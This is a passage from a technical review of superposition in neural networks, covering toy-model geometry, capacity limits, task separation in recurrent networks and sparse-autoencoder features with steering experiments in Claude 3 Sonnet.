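Each fraction is the number of dimensions divided by the number of features. Shi and colleagues give a general bound that explains why. If n directions of length 1 lie in m dimensions, the squared cosines between each direction and every other, summed over all directions, total at least n(n − m)/m. When the directions reach this minimum and share the overlap equally, the denominator of each feature's dimensionality is n/m, so its dimensionality is m/n. Other arrangements can waste space. The two features with a cosine of 0.5 from the opening example each have a dimensionality of 0.8, so together they use only 1.6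 of their two dimensions.

The bound does not explain why trained networks use only a few of the possible fractions. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, varying the sparsity. The average number of dimensions per feature stayed near 1 and then near 1/2 over wide ranges of sparsity, although they had expected it to change smoothly. The dimensionalities of individual features clustered at the fractions in the table.

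Part of the explanation is geometric. If every represented feature is a vector of length 1, minimizing the loss means arranging the features as points on a sphere so that they interfere as little as possible. This resembles the Thomson problem in physics, the problem of finding how electrons that repel one another will settle on a sphere. The solutions are often regular shapes whose corners are all alike, so all the features in a shape have the same dimensionality.

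In higher dimensions, the features also split into small, mutually orthogonal groups. With five features in three dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found features with 2/3 or 1/2 of a dimension each, as if three formed a triangle and two an antipodal pair. An even split of 3/5 each would have the minimum total overlap (3.33 instead of 3.5), so the network is not simply minimizing overlap. But every overlap within these groups is negative, so the ReLU can remove it when only one feature is active. Features in different groups cannot interfere, which also makes it less likely that several errors will add up.

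The neat fractions depend on the features being equally common and important. In a pentagon of features that were each active 5 percent of the time, making one feature rarer at first distorted the shape smoothly. When that feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement changed to two antipodal pairs, and the network dropped the rare feature. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the geometry was partly specific to their toy model.

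The clustering is a kind of discreteness in the set of arrangements that training can produce. It is not state discreteness, because the trained network's activity still varies smoothly with the strengths of its features.

### How many features can be active at once

In the triangle, how well features can be read out depends on how many are active. If only one feature is active, the other two receive negative interference, so the ReLU read-out is exact at any strength. If all three are equally active, their directions cancel, and no decoder can distinguish this input from one with no active features.

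Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate the intermediate cases with colours. They represent red, green and blue by the three directions of a triangle, so a dark red with strengths (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon with strengths (1, 2/3, 2/3) produce the same two numbers. If every colour contains at most two of the three primaries, each pair of numbers matches only one colour.

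The network's simple read-out may not find the answer even when it is unique. Suppose red has strength 1 and green has strength 0.4. The read-out is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for red and 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 for green, which the ReLU turns into 0. Green therefore disappears from the output, even though a decoder designed for inputs with at most two colours could recover both strengths exactly.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved how many features can be active before the ReLU read-out fails to identify them. To simplify the problem, they made each feature either on or off and required only that the read-out be positive for exactly the features that are on. When the number of features n far exceeds the number of dimensions m, some pairs of feature directions must have cosines of at least about 1/√m, so the best arrangements keep all cosines near that size. In the worst case, the interference from all k active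 features has the same sign and adds up to about k/√m, which is small compared with the signal only if k is at most of order √m. If the features are active at random, positive and negative interference mostly cancel, leaving about √(k/m). The read-out then works for k up to about m/log n, and the capacity of Frady and colleagues' random codes grows at the same rate.

For a million features in 10,000 dimensions, these expressions give about 100 active features in the worst case and 700 in the random case, ignoring constant factors. The worst-case figure holds for any combination of features if their directions are spread as evenly as possible, while the random-case figure requires features to switch on independently.

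A more powerful decoder can do better than the worst-case limit. Shi and colleagues report that a single linear map needs a width of nearly k² to read every possible combination of k active features to a fixed accuracy. A decoder that searches for a small set of features consistent with the activity needs only about k log(n/k). For k = 100 active features out of n = 1,000,000, again ignoring constants, the linear map needs about 10,000 dimensions and the search about 900. An ordinary network layer applies a linear map and a simple nonlinearity, so it may be unable to use everything its input contains.

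Small overlaps also make the read-out vulnerable to attack. An attacker can slightly change many other features, each in the direction that most disturbs the target, so that the errors add up instead of cancelling. Elhage and colleagues tested this with changes of up to a tenth of the typical input size. The harm from these attacks more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. A low average loss therefore does not guarantee that features can be read separately on worst-case inputs.

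### Features that occur together

The thresholds for antipodal pairs, the fractions of a dimension and the limit of m/log n all rest on the assumption that features are independent. Real features are often correlated. For example, fur and ears tend to appear in the same pictures, and "January" and "February" in the same texts.

Elhage and colleagues found that correlation changes which features share a dimension. They trained networks to represent two pairs of features in two dimensions. Features that always occurred together received orthogonal directions, while features that never occurred together received opposite ones, which let them share a dimension without interfering with each other. In a larger network with two sets of ten features in ten dimensions, the features within each set were nearly orthogonal, so there was almost no interference when only one set was active.

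With three correlated pairs of features in two dimensions, the network had too little room to keep the features in each pair orthogonal, so it placed them side by side. When the features were active more than about 5 percent of the time, some pairs began to collapse into a single direction that represented the sum of the two features. The difference between the two features was lost, so they could no longer be read separately.

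In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied more realistic correlations. They trained a network of the same design to compress and rebuild lists of the words that occurred in passages of Wikipedia. Each of the 10,000 common words in the vocabulary was a feature, either present or absent.

They distinguish two kinds of superposition. Features are in linear superposition if a linear decoder can recover them to the required accuracy, and in non-linear superposition if only a non-linear decoder can. The antipodal pair is an example of non-linear superposition. If the two features are independent and each is either on or off, the best linear decoder explains only half of each feature's variance, however rarely the features are on. A ReLU decoder explains about 99 percent when each is on 1 percent of the time.

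Linear superposition of more features than dimensions is possible only if the features do not vary freely. For example, if feature 3 is always the average of features 1 and 2, two dimensions are enough for all three. In natural text, many words are partly predictable from others, so the presence of one word can help a decoder reconstruct another. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference. "December" and "Christmas" have overlapping directions, so when both words occur, each strengthens the read-out of the other. If all twelve months occur without "Christmas", their effects on the read-out of "Christmas" almost cancel.

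The directions of the months form a circle in calendar order, because neighbouring months tend to occur in the same passages. A linear decoder recovered 98 percent of the variance of the months, although no two of their directions were orthogonal. The months are an easy case, since a linear decoder can separate any twelve linearly independent directions, so the counts for a larger vocabulary are more informative. In a network with 800 dimensions, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition and 4,073 others were in non-linear superposition. A word counted as recovered if at least half of its variance was recovered. Because fewer words were in linear superposition than there were dimensions, the network represented more words than it had dimensions only with the help of the ReLU.

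Training conditions also affect which kind of superposition develops. Filtering out interference requires each represented feature to have a direction of length about 1, so the total squared length grows with the number of features. A linear solution keeps this total down to the number of dimensions. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights during training, therefore favours linear superposition. In Prieto and colleagues' networks, related words formed clusters with only 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but reappeared when the researchers added weight decay.

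Constructive interference can make a feature look more distinct than it is. The network recovered more than half of the variance of "Beatles" and of the band members' surnames across ordinary passages, but almost none when one of these words was the only input. A test that averages over ordinary text would not reveal this failure. In 81 percent of the passages that contained "Beatles", the surrounding words improved its read-out, and the bias and the ReLU suppressed false alarms in similar passages without the word. Removing the surnames from the activity would probably also weaken the read-out of "Beatles", which would make it hard to change one of these features without affecting the others.

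A circle of directions is not by itself evidence of superposition. Prieto and colleagues trained another network to output the relative positions of pairs of American cities, and its representations of the cities formed a map. The network had learned two continuous features, roughly east–west and north–south position, which needed only two directions. When the researchers kept those two directions and removed the rest of the activity, accuracy fell only from 98 to 93 percent. Removing the two directions instead reduced it to 22 percent. The network represented each of the thousand cities as a position in the same space, so it did not need a thousand overlapping features.

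### Storing features and computing with them

Most layers of a network compute new features from their input, so interference can affect the computation as well as the read-out.

Elhage and colleagues trained a network to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 hidden neurons. A ReLU neuron can pass on either the positive or the negative part of a feature, and the two parts add up to the absolute value:

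|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

If features don't share neurons, each feature needs two, so 40 neurons can handle only 20 features. When the features were often active, every neuron served a single feature. As the features became rarer, neurons began to serve several at once, starting with the less important features, until every neuron was highly polysemantic. The network still computed useful approximations.

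In one network, Elhage and colleagues found that two features shared a neuron unequally. For example, feature A could enter the neuron with a weight of 2 and leave with a weight of 1/2, while feature B enters with −1/2 and leaves with 2. If A is 1 and B is 0, the neuron's activity is 2, which gives the correct value of 1 for A but adds an error of 4 to B's output. If B is −1 and A is 0, the activity is 1/2, which gives the correct value of 1 for B and adds an error of only 0.25 to A's output. A's output therefore suffers less interference than B's. When A would disturb B's output, a second neuron strongly inhibits that output, and the final ReLU sets the negative result to zero.

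Computing features nevertheless requires more neurons than storing them. Shi and colleagues report a result of Adler and Shavit (2024) on networks that compute many new on-off features, each from a few existing ones. If few features are active at once, the number that a layer can store grows exponentially with its width, but the number of new features that a network with m neurons can compute grows no faster than about m²/log m. Ignoring constants, this limit is on the order of 100,000 features for 1,000 neurons, so sharing neurons can still be very efficient.

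The limit is plausible because weights of limited precision can store only so much information, which also limited the exponential memory circuits. About m² weights connect one layer of m neurons to another, and they must specify which existing features go into each new one. With enough new features, the weights cannot store this specification, even if the neurons' activity could represent all the new features.

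The limit applies to a network design that must be able to carry out every task in a large family by changing its weights. A particular task may have regularities that let it be specified much more briefly. The absolute-value network shows that networks can compute with overlapping features, but because it applies the same function to every feature, it provides little evidence about how close they can come to the limit.

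## Two tasks on the same neurons in recurrent networks

The toy networks computed one simple function of many features. Brains and larger networks perform whole tasks, and many of their neurons take part in several. If two tasks use the same neurons, silencing some of them will usually disturb both. The tasks could still be functionally discrete if each depended on its own directions of activity. Researchers can test this in an artificial network by removing chosen directions while it runs.

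### Eleven tasks in one network

In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained recurrent networks of 256 units each. The units in a recurrent network feed back into one another, so their activity depends on earlier activity as well as current input. At every 20-millisecond step, a unit kept 80 percent of its activity and added 20 percent of a function of its total input. In some networks this function was tanh, which gives values between −1 and 1. In others it was softplus, which gives positive values with no upper limit.

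Each network learned eleven tasks from a set that Yang and colleagues used in 2019. The stimuli are directions on a circle and reach the network through two separate channels. Another group of inputs, with one unit per task, indicates which task to perform. The network usually responds with a direction. After training, the networks were more than 95 percent accurate on every task.

Saha and colleagues mainly compared the tasks Anti and DM1. In Anti, the network sees one stimulus and must respond in the opposite direction. In DM1, it sees two stimuli and must respond in the direction of the stronger one. The researchers chose this pair because one task requires reversing a direction and the other comparing strengths.

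They first looked for specialized units. They counted a unit as specialized if its activity varied more than three times as much across the trials of one task as across those of the other. By this measure, 74 percent of units in softplus networks were specialized, but only 30 percent of those in tanh networks. According to Saha and colleagues, Yang's group had concluded from the same contrast that tanh networks lack modular structure.

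### Reordering, rotating and stretching

Saha and colleagues tested that conclusion using double dissociation, a method from the study of brain damage. In a double dissociation, one injury impairs function A and spares B, and another impairs B and spares A. A single dissociation is weaker evidence, since B may survive an injury only because it is easier than A. If a different injury impairs B and spares A, a difference in difficulty cannot explain both results.

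To apply this test inside a network, they multiplied the activity vector by a matrix Q and divided the resulting 256 numbers into three blocks, one for each task and one for everything else. They tried three kinds of matrix:

- A permutation only reorders the units, so it can separate the tasks only if they use different units.
- An orthogonal matrix rotates the space (or reflects it), so it can separate tasks that use the same units but orthogonal subspaces. The two features rotated by 45 degrees in the opening section are a case of this kind.
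- An invertible matrix can also stretch and shear the space, so it can separate subspaces that are not orthogonal.

Every permutation is an orthogonal matrix and every orthogonal matrix is invertible, so each test is more permissive than the one before. Saha and colleagues call the corresponding properties unit-level, orthogonal and linear modularity.

An invertible matrix can place the two features with a cosine of 0.5 on separate axes, which a rotation can't do because it preserves the 60-degree angle between them. The matrix converts the activity (4, 1.73) into the feature strengths (3, 2). Setting the first strength to zero and applying the inverse matrix gives (1, 1.73), the activity that feature 2 would produce alone. The experimenter doesn't need to know the strength of feature 1 in advance, because the matrix calculates it from the activity on each occasion.

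Separating directions that almost coincide magnifies noise, as it does with the corrected read-out, so the method limits the condition number, which is the ratio between the matrix's greatest and least stretch. Separating two directions with a cosine of 0.5 requires a condition number of about 1.7, and a cosine of 0.99 requires about 14.

Saha and colleagues trained each matrix together with two linear read-outs, so that each task's block contained enough information to produce the correct responses for that task. They then ran the original network on new trials. At every time step, they applied Q, set one block to zero, applied the inverse of Q and let the network continue from the altered activity. Their index of double dissociation is

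D = max(0, min(s₁, s₂) − max(c₁, c₂))

where sᵢ is the loss of accuracy on task i after removal of its own block, and cᵢ is the loss on task i after removal of the other task's block. The index takes the weaker of the two intended effects and subtracts the worse of the two side effects. Suppose that removing block 1 lowers accuracy by 0.6 on task 1 and by 0.1 on task 2, but removing block 2 lowers both by 0.5. The result is a single dissociation, and the index is 0.

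### Mixed neurons, largely separate tasks

The index for Anti and DM1 depended on both the kind of network and the kind of matrix.

| Method of separation | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Units ranked by how much they vary in each task | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Learned reordering of the units | at least 0.59 | 0.08 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Bounded invertible matrix | 0.70 | 0.47 |

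In the softplus network, removing units was enough to separate the tasks. In the tanh network, even the learned reordering barely separated them, so any group of units important for one task was also important for the other. Rotation neither adds nor discards information. It only lets the experimenter remove a combination of activities from all the units instead of whole units. Since this raised the index from 0.08 to 0.37, the tanh network must have carried out much of the two tasks in different directions across the same neurons.

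An answer counts as correct if it is within 36 degrees of the target, so a network that responded in random directions would be right a fifth of the time. The index can therefore exceed about 0.8 only if removal makes the responses systematically wrong. Relative to that value, the separation is nearly complete in the softplus network and substantial but partial in the tanh network, where the index is 0.47.

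Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, had already inferred from correlations that tanh networks contain clusters that are "not aligned to unit axes". They also explain why softplus networks differ. Computations that might interfere with each other work best in orthogonal subspaces, and if activity can only be positive and training penalizes high activity, this favours separate units. Two orthogonal patterns of nonnegative activity cannot share an active unit, because nothing could cancel that unit's positive contribution to their dot product. With tanh, negative contributions can cancel positive ones, as they do for the two rotated features.

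According to *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024), whether neurons specialize also depends on which combinations of values the variables can take in the data. Neurons can specialize even when the variables are statistically dependent, provided that each variable can take its full range whatever the value of the other.

A second experiment produced a clearer case of non-orthogonal subspaces. Saha and colleagues trained ten tanh networks on a task from Mante and colleagues (2013). The network receives noisy evidence about motion and colour at the same time, and a context signal indicates which to report. An invertible matrix separated motion from colour, but neither removing units nor rotating the space did.

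| What was removed | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87% | 87% |
| Motion block | 51% | 84% |
| Colour block | 85% | 56% |
| Everything else | 72% | 72% |

Calculated from the unrounded accuracies, the intended losses are 0.364 and 0.314 and the larger side effect is 0.036. The index is the smaller intended loss minus the larger side effect, 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. Because guessing gives 50 percent accuracy, the index could hardly be higher than 0.37, and 0.28 is about three quarters of that. Removing the rest of the activity impaired both decisions equally. Motion and colour therefore had largely separate subspaces but also depended on activity outside them, so this is a case of partial superposition.

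In the same networks, Saha and colleagues found the single direction that best predicted the strength of the motion evidence and the one that best predicted the strength of the colour evidence. Each explained about three quarters of the variance, and the two were almost orthogonal. Motion and colour could therefore be read separately along these directions, but removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so the network's decisions hardly depended on them.

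### Whether the matrix creates the separation

A matrix trained to separate two tasks might create a division that the network does not have. The training objective gives some protection against this because it requires each block to contain enough information for its own task, but does not require that removing the block make that task fail or leave the other task intact. Saha and colleagues then measured these effects of removal on 500 held-out trials per task.

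The values Saha and colleagues report may still be somewhat too high, for two reasons. Every 100 rounds of training, they scored the matrix with a rough measure of selective damage, and they kept the highest-scoring version. Their reported values for the invertible matrix, 0.70 and 0.47, also match the highest they found across all the block sizes and stretching limits they tried. They do not state how many networks these figures come from.

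Pairs of tasks that share computation suggest that choosing the best settings for each pair isn't enough to produce a dissociation. DlyDM1 requires the same comparison as DM1, but with a delay between the stimuli. CtxDM1 also requires it, but the network must ignore stimuli from the other channel. With those settings, the index for DM1 and DlyDM1 was 0.05 in softplus networks and 0.00 in tanh networks, and the results for DM1 and CtxDM1 were almost the same. A double dissociation is hardly possible when one task contains the other, because removing the comparison impairs both. DlyDM1 might still have a separate memory component that could be removed without harming DM1, but that would be a single dissociation, for which the index is 0.

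Saha and colleagues ran two more direct controls on the ten motion-and-colour networks. For each learned matrix, they generated 100 random ones with the same amounts of stretching but different orientations. They also trained new matrices on shuffled answers. The average index was 0.26 for the learned matrices, 0.001 for the random ones and 0.01 for those trained on shuffled answers, so flexibility alone does not produce the separation. They did not report these controls for Anti and DM1, where the main evidence is the failures on related pairs.

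These controls do not identify what each block represents. Throughout a trial, the network receives a signal that indicates the task. Removing the DM1 block might erase the network's representation of this signal and leave its ability to compare stimuli intact. Testing the network on the other tasks after the removal could help settle this. Performance on DlyDM1 and CtxDM1 should also fall if the block carries the comparison, but not if it carries only the label for DM1.

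### Images and sentences

Saha and colleagues also applied the three kinds of matrix to existing vision and language models. They write in the abstract that these models show dissociations "under subspace ablation", meaning the removal of subspaces. However, they measured retrieval in these models, and in the discussion they propose removal as a next step.

For images, the researchers aimed to separate content, such as the objects and their layout, from artistic style. They redrew 800 photographs in the styles of 800 pictures. They trained one block to give similar values to the same scene in different styles, and another to do so for different scenes in the same style. They tested the matrix on 10,000 images made from 100 new scenes and 100 new styles, checking whether each image's nearest neighbours in a block had the same content or style.

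When the matrix could only reorder units in Swin-Base, a widely used vision model, an image's neighbours in the style block shared its style 1.1 times as often as its neighbours in the content block. The ratio rose to 7.2 with rotation and 16.1 with an invertible matrix. The corresponding ratios for content were 1.0, 2.6 and 5.3. Most other kinds of vision model gave similar results, but in the ResNet family all ratios with an invertible matrix were below 1.3. When the researchers shuffled the labels for Swin-Base, the ratios stayed near 1. The method also did not separate the content of handwritten digit images from the identity of the digit, which is the correct result because the content determines which digit it is.

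For language, they tried to separate meaning from grammatical structure. One block had to group paraphrases, and the other had to group sentences with the same template but different words. In GPT-2 XL, reordering units did not separate the two. With an invertible matrix, the meaning block retrieved only about 5 percent as many grammatical matches as the grammar block did, and the grammar block retrieved about 21 percent as many paraphrases as the meaning block did.

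Vocabulary may explain part of this separation. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrases often share words, so the meaning block could partly represent vocabulary. They found that sentences with the same structure rarely had the same word in the same position, but in their printed examples such sentences do share small words like "through" and "when".

Retrieval tests measure whether style and content can be read out separately, and the motion-and-colour networks show that separately readable variables can be far from functionally discrete. A model might have a subspace from which style is easy to read and still use both the style and content subspaces to classify objects. The brain comparisons have the same limitation. The style block better predicted activity in early visual areas, and the content block better predicted activity in higher ones, but a block can predict brain activity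 well without the brain or the model using it separately.

### What a double dissociation can prove

Neuropsychologists long treated double dissociations as evidence that two functions depend on separate parts of the brain. Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, questioned the locality assumption behind such inferences, which is that after an injury, the undamaged components work as they did before. Farah argued that this is probably false in general, because processing in the brain is distributed and its components interact.

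She discussed selective impairments in knowledge of living things, in disengaging visual attention, and in consciously recognizing faces. According to LibreTexts, she modeled each impairment with a distributed network. Damaging one part of a network produced a deficit similar to the patients', although the network was not supposed to have a separate component for the lost ability. If it had none, a selective deficit does not establish that the brain has a component dedicated to that ability.

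Commentators questioned how much this argument established. Goel, Nichelli and Grafman (1997), in *What is the locality assumption and how is it violated?*, asked how her models violate locality. The answer is not obvious, because the surviving units of a damaged network keep their weights and respond to a given input as before, though the inputs they receive have changed. An early reply, *Local representations without the locality assumption* (1994), argued that one can reject the assumption without accepting that representations are distributed.

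Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005) objected that Farah had assumed her networks were distributed throughout without checking what their units did. According to LibreTexts, they trained a network with 16 hidden units on a logic problem, worked out how local each unit's function was, and then removed one unit at a time. Removing units with more local functions caused more severe and specific deficits. They concluded that a model can show a double dissociation only if its functions are localized to some extent. Dawson wrote the LibreTexts chapter, so its account of the dispute comes from one of the participants.

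For damage to units, the eleven-task networks support Medler and colleagues' conclusion. Removing units produced a double dissociation in the softplus network, where most units were specialized, but not in the tanh network. However, the tanh network's tasks did dissociate when Saha and colleagues removed directions that ran through many units, so "localized" cannot mean located in particular units. If localization includes subspaces, Medler and colleagues' conclusion still holds.

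Brain injuries destroy neurons in a particular place and cannot remove a direction of activity spread over a whole population. Studies of patients can therefore separate two functions only if they depend on different tissue. Two functions that injuries always impair together could still occupy separate subspaces of the same neurons. This may be relevant to human language, since researchers have not reliably separated syntax from meaning in the small volumes of tissue that brain scans distinguish.

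### Tasks that reuse the same dynamics

The failures with DM1 and its relatives suggest that the separable parts of a network may be computations that several tasks share. Driscoll and colleagues studied this in networks that learned 15 tasks. They looked for fixed points, which are states the network would stay in if its input did not change. They call the arrangement of these points and the flow of activity around them a dynamical motif.

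When the network must remember a direction, its fixed points form a ring. The stimulus moves the activity to a place on the ring, where it stays after the stimulus ends. This memory is not state-discrete, because there are stable states all the way around the ring. When the same network must remember only the category of the stimulus, it uses two separate stable points, one for each category, so this memory is state-discrete.

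To find out whether two tasks use the same motif, Driscoll and colleagues gradually changed the input that specifies one task into the input for the other and located the fixed points at each step. If the points moved smoothly without appearing, disappearing or changing stability, they counted the motif as shared. They tried this with MemoryPro, in which the network remembers a direction and then responds in it, and MemoryAnti, in which it responds in the opposite direction. While the stimulus was present, the activity moved towards different fixed points in the two tasks. During the memory and response periods, both tasks used the same ring.

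For other tasks, this method detected no shared motifs. The relevant fixed point jumped abruptly between DelayAnti and ReactPro, which differ in both the direction and the timing of the response. Driscoll and colleagues point out that a different series of intermediate inputs might have connected the two smoothly, so the method is better at finding shared motifs than at ruling them out.

In the toy models, features shared dimensions because there were too few dimensions for all of them. Such a shortage does not explain the shared motifs, because tasks still shared motifs when Driscoll and colleagues trained networks almost ten times as large, without noise. They suggest that the networks reuse motifs because the tasks consist of common subtasks.

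Damage to a shared motif affects all the tasks that use it. In a softplus network, Driscoll and colleagues silenced a cluster of units that was active mainly when the network had to reverse a direction. Performance fell on the tasks that required a reversal, while the fixed points for MemoryPro hardly changed. Silencing another cluster impaired only tasks with a delayed response. The functionally discrete item here is an operation such as "reverse the direction". It resembles the common state that Davies required for mastery of a concept, because several abilities fail together without it. Clusters match operations only approximately, since the cluster boundaries were partly arbitrary and the researchers sometimes silenced two clusters together.

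Sharing can also make it easier to add a task without disturbing the others. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on DelayAnti, which requires reversing a direction, and MemoryPro, which requires remembering one. They then taught the networks MemoryAnti by training only the weights from a new input unit that signalled this task. The networks learned it quickly, with all the weights used by the old tasks unchanged. Networks that had never learned to reverse a direction learned MemoryAnti much more slowly or not at all. The new weights have the same role as the private weights for "eggs" in Network A, but here they make the network combine operations it has already learned.

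In networks trained on economic choices, only some tasks also share a subspace. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* examined 20 networks, each trained on five tasks. Four of the tasks used largely overlapping subspaces while the network was receiving the signal for the task. The fifth, in which the options appear one after another and the network has to remember them, used a subspace almost orthogonal to the others.

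Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence in monkeys, as reported in *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*. They recorded from neurons while the monkeys switched between three related tasks. The same subspaces represented task-relevant information in more than one task, though each task engaged them differently. These recordings do not establish that the monkeys' performance depends on the shared subspaces, since in the motion-and-colour networks what could be predicted from activity differed from what the networks used. To establish that, researchers would have to disrupt activity along a shared subspace's directions and check that performance suffers on the tasks that use it but not on others.

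## Overlapping features in a language model: Claude 3 Sonnet

Saha and colleagues chose the tasks they wanted to separate before they trained their matrices, but nobody has a list of what a large language model represents. Researchers have to estimate both the features and their directions from the model's activity. The best-known attempt, Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (first published in May 2024), used sparse autoencoders to find millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time the company's medium-sized model. The researchers then changed the strength of some features and recorded how the model's answers changed. Later studies have measured how such changes affect other features and compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods.

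### From an activity vector to a short list

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer reads a shared activity vector, called the residual stream, and adds its output to it. A sparse autoencoder represents one such vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

First, an encoder calculates a strength for every entry in the dictionary:

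fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here x is the activity vector, eᵢ is the direction the encoder uses to read entry i, and bᵢ is a learned bias. The ReLU turns negative results into zero, so most entries are usually off. A decoder then rebuilds the vector from the entries that are on:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

where dᵢ is the direction of entry i and b is a learned constant. Researchers usually call the entries "features" and the decoder's directions "feature directions". Training adjusts all these numbers to minimize the average of

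L = |x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ|dᵢ|

over many tokens. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active entries. It includes the length of each direction because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making the strengths small and the directions long. Researchers choose the number of entries and the weight λ of the penalty, but they don't tell the autoencoder which features to look for.

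The three directions in a plane from the opening section show what this achieves. Suppose the encoder has these weights:

| Feature | Decoder direction | Encoder direction | Encoder bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, −0.58) | 0 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | (1, 1.73) | −1 |
| 3 | (−0.5, 0.87) | (−1, 0.58) | 0 |

If only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, the activity is (1, 0). The encoder gives 1 for feature 1, 1 − 1 = 0 for feature 2, and −1 for feature 3, which the ReLU turns into 0. A tied read-out would have given 0.5 for feature 2. The encoder is also correct when only feature 2 or only feature 3 is present at strength 1. Its direction for feature 1 is the corrected read-out from the opening section, which removed the interference from feature 2.

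When features 1 and 3 are both present at strength 1, they produce the same activity as feature 2 alone. Both descriptions reconstruct the activity perfectly, but the penalty is λ for feature 2 and 2λ for the pair. Training therefore favours feature 2, and the encoder outputs it even when features 1 and 3 are the ones present.

The penalty also distorts the strengths. If a single feature of strength s is present and its direction has length 1, the loss (s − f)² + λf is smallest when the encoder's estimate f is s − λ/2, which is too low. *Scaling Monosemanticity* calls this shrinkage and considers it significantly harmful to performance. Newer designs try to avoid it. *LangFIR* (2026) describes TopK autoencoders, which keep only the K largest strengths, and JumpReLU autoencoders, which leave a strength unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise set it to zero. *Steering LLMs?*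 (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) uses JumpReLU autoencoders whose penalty depends on how many features are active, so it is no larger for a strong feature than for a weak one.

### Three dictionaries for one layer

Anthropic's researchers applied the method to the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, where they expected to find abstract features. The residual stream adds up the outputs of all earlier layers, so a feature that several layers produce together appears there as a whole. The researchers trained dictionaries of three sizes and counted an entry as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

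| Entries in the dictionary | Dead entries | Working entries |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 12 million |

With each dictionary, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activity. In the largest dictionary, 300 features are about one in 40,000 of the working features.

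Because of dead entries, the largest dictionary has eight times as many entries as the middle one but only about four times as many working ones. It is also incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60 percent of them. Common concepts were more likely to have their own feature. As a rough rule, a concept had an even chance of having one when its frequency in the training data was about 1 divided by the number of working entries. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would then need a dictionary with about a billion working entries for an even chance.

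A concept can be represented even when no single feature stands for it. The researchers point out that a feature for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City. This is composition in Olah's sense, in which a few shared features specify many things.

The number of features per dimension was known for the toy networks but is not known for Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic did not publish the model's size, and the dictionaries do not measure how many features it has, because the researchers chose the number of entries in each one.

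### What the Golden Gate Bridge feature responds to

One feature in the largest dictionary responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. To test how specific it is, the researchers had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 cases in which it was active, from 0 (the feature is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (it cleanly identifies the text). The strongest activations were nearly all on references to the bridge. Weaker ones also occurred on references to other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. Features for brain science, transport infrastructure and famous landmarks also became less specific as their activation weakened. The researchers picked all four features because they were easy to interpret, so the ratings do not show how specific a typical feature is.

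It is harder to test whether a feature responds every time its concept appears. As a basic check, the researchers gave the model the first sentence of the Golden Gate Bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. The Golden Gate Bridge feature had the highest average activity of any feature in every language. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text.

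The features did not simply correspond to single neurons. For 82 percent of the features tested in the smallest dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation with the feature above 0.3. Randomly chosen features were also easier to interpret than randomly chosen neurons. As with the two rotated features in the opening section, content that is hard to find in single neurons may be easy to read along directions in activation space.

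The strong activations are good evidence that the Golden Gate Bridge can be read separately from other contents, but the feature has no state discreteness. Its strength varies continuously, and the boundary between "on" and "off" is partly arbitrary, since rounding weak activations down to zero hardly increased the reconstruction error. The weak responses to other landmarks could mean that the model represents degrees of confidence or relatedness, but they could also come from a flawed dictionary or from interference between overlapping directions. We cannot tell from the ratings which explanation is correct.

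Features with related meanings overlap more. The directions with the highest cosines to the Golden Gate Bridge feature included those for Alcatraz and the Presidio, two other San Francisco sites. The directions for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite had lower cosines, and those for tourist attractions abroad, such as the Isle of Skye, had lower ones still. Prieto and colleagues found similar clusters of related words in their much smaller networks, where the overlap could help the read-out. This pattern is a disadvantage for someone who wants to change one feature, because the change is most likely to disturb related contents.

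A single phrase also activates several features with closely related meanings. At the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the most active features after the one for the Golden Gate Bridge itself were those for the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu.

### Amplifying the feature

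To find out whether a feature affects the model's behaviour, the researchers set its strength to a chosen value c and let the rest of the model run on the altered activity. Engineers call this feature steering. The researchers kept the part of the activity that the autoencoder had failed to rebuild, so the altered vector is

x + (c − fᵢ)dᵢ

The intervention therefore only adds or subtracts a multiple of one direction. As in the opening section, removing a feature by subtraction requires knowing its strength, which the encoder estimates here at every token.

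When the researchers set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest observed value, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. Raising a feature for errors in computer code made the model predict an error message for correct code. Setting that feature to a strongly negative value made the model respond to faulty code with the output the code would have produced without the fault. The researchers had interpreted the bridge feature only from texts that activate it, and they amplified it in a text where it was inactive, so they had not fitted the interpretation to the result.

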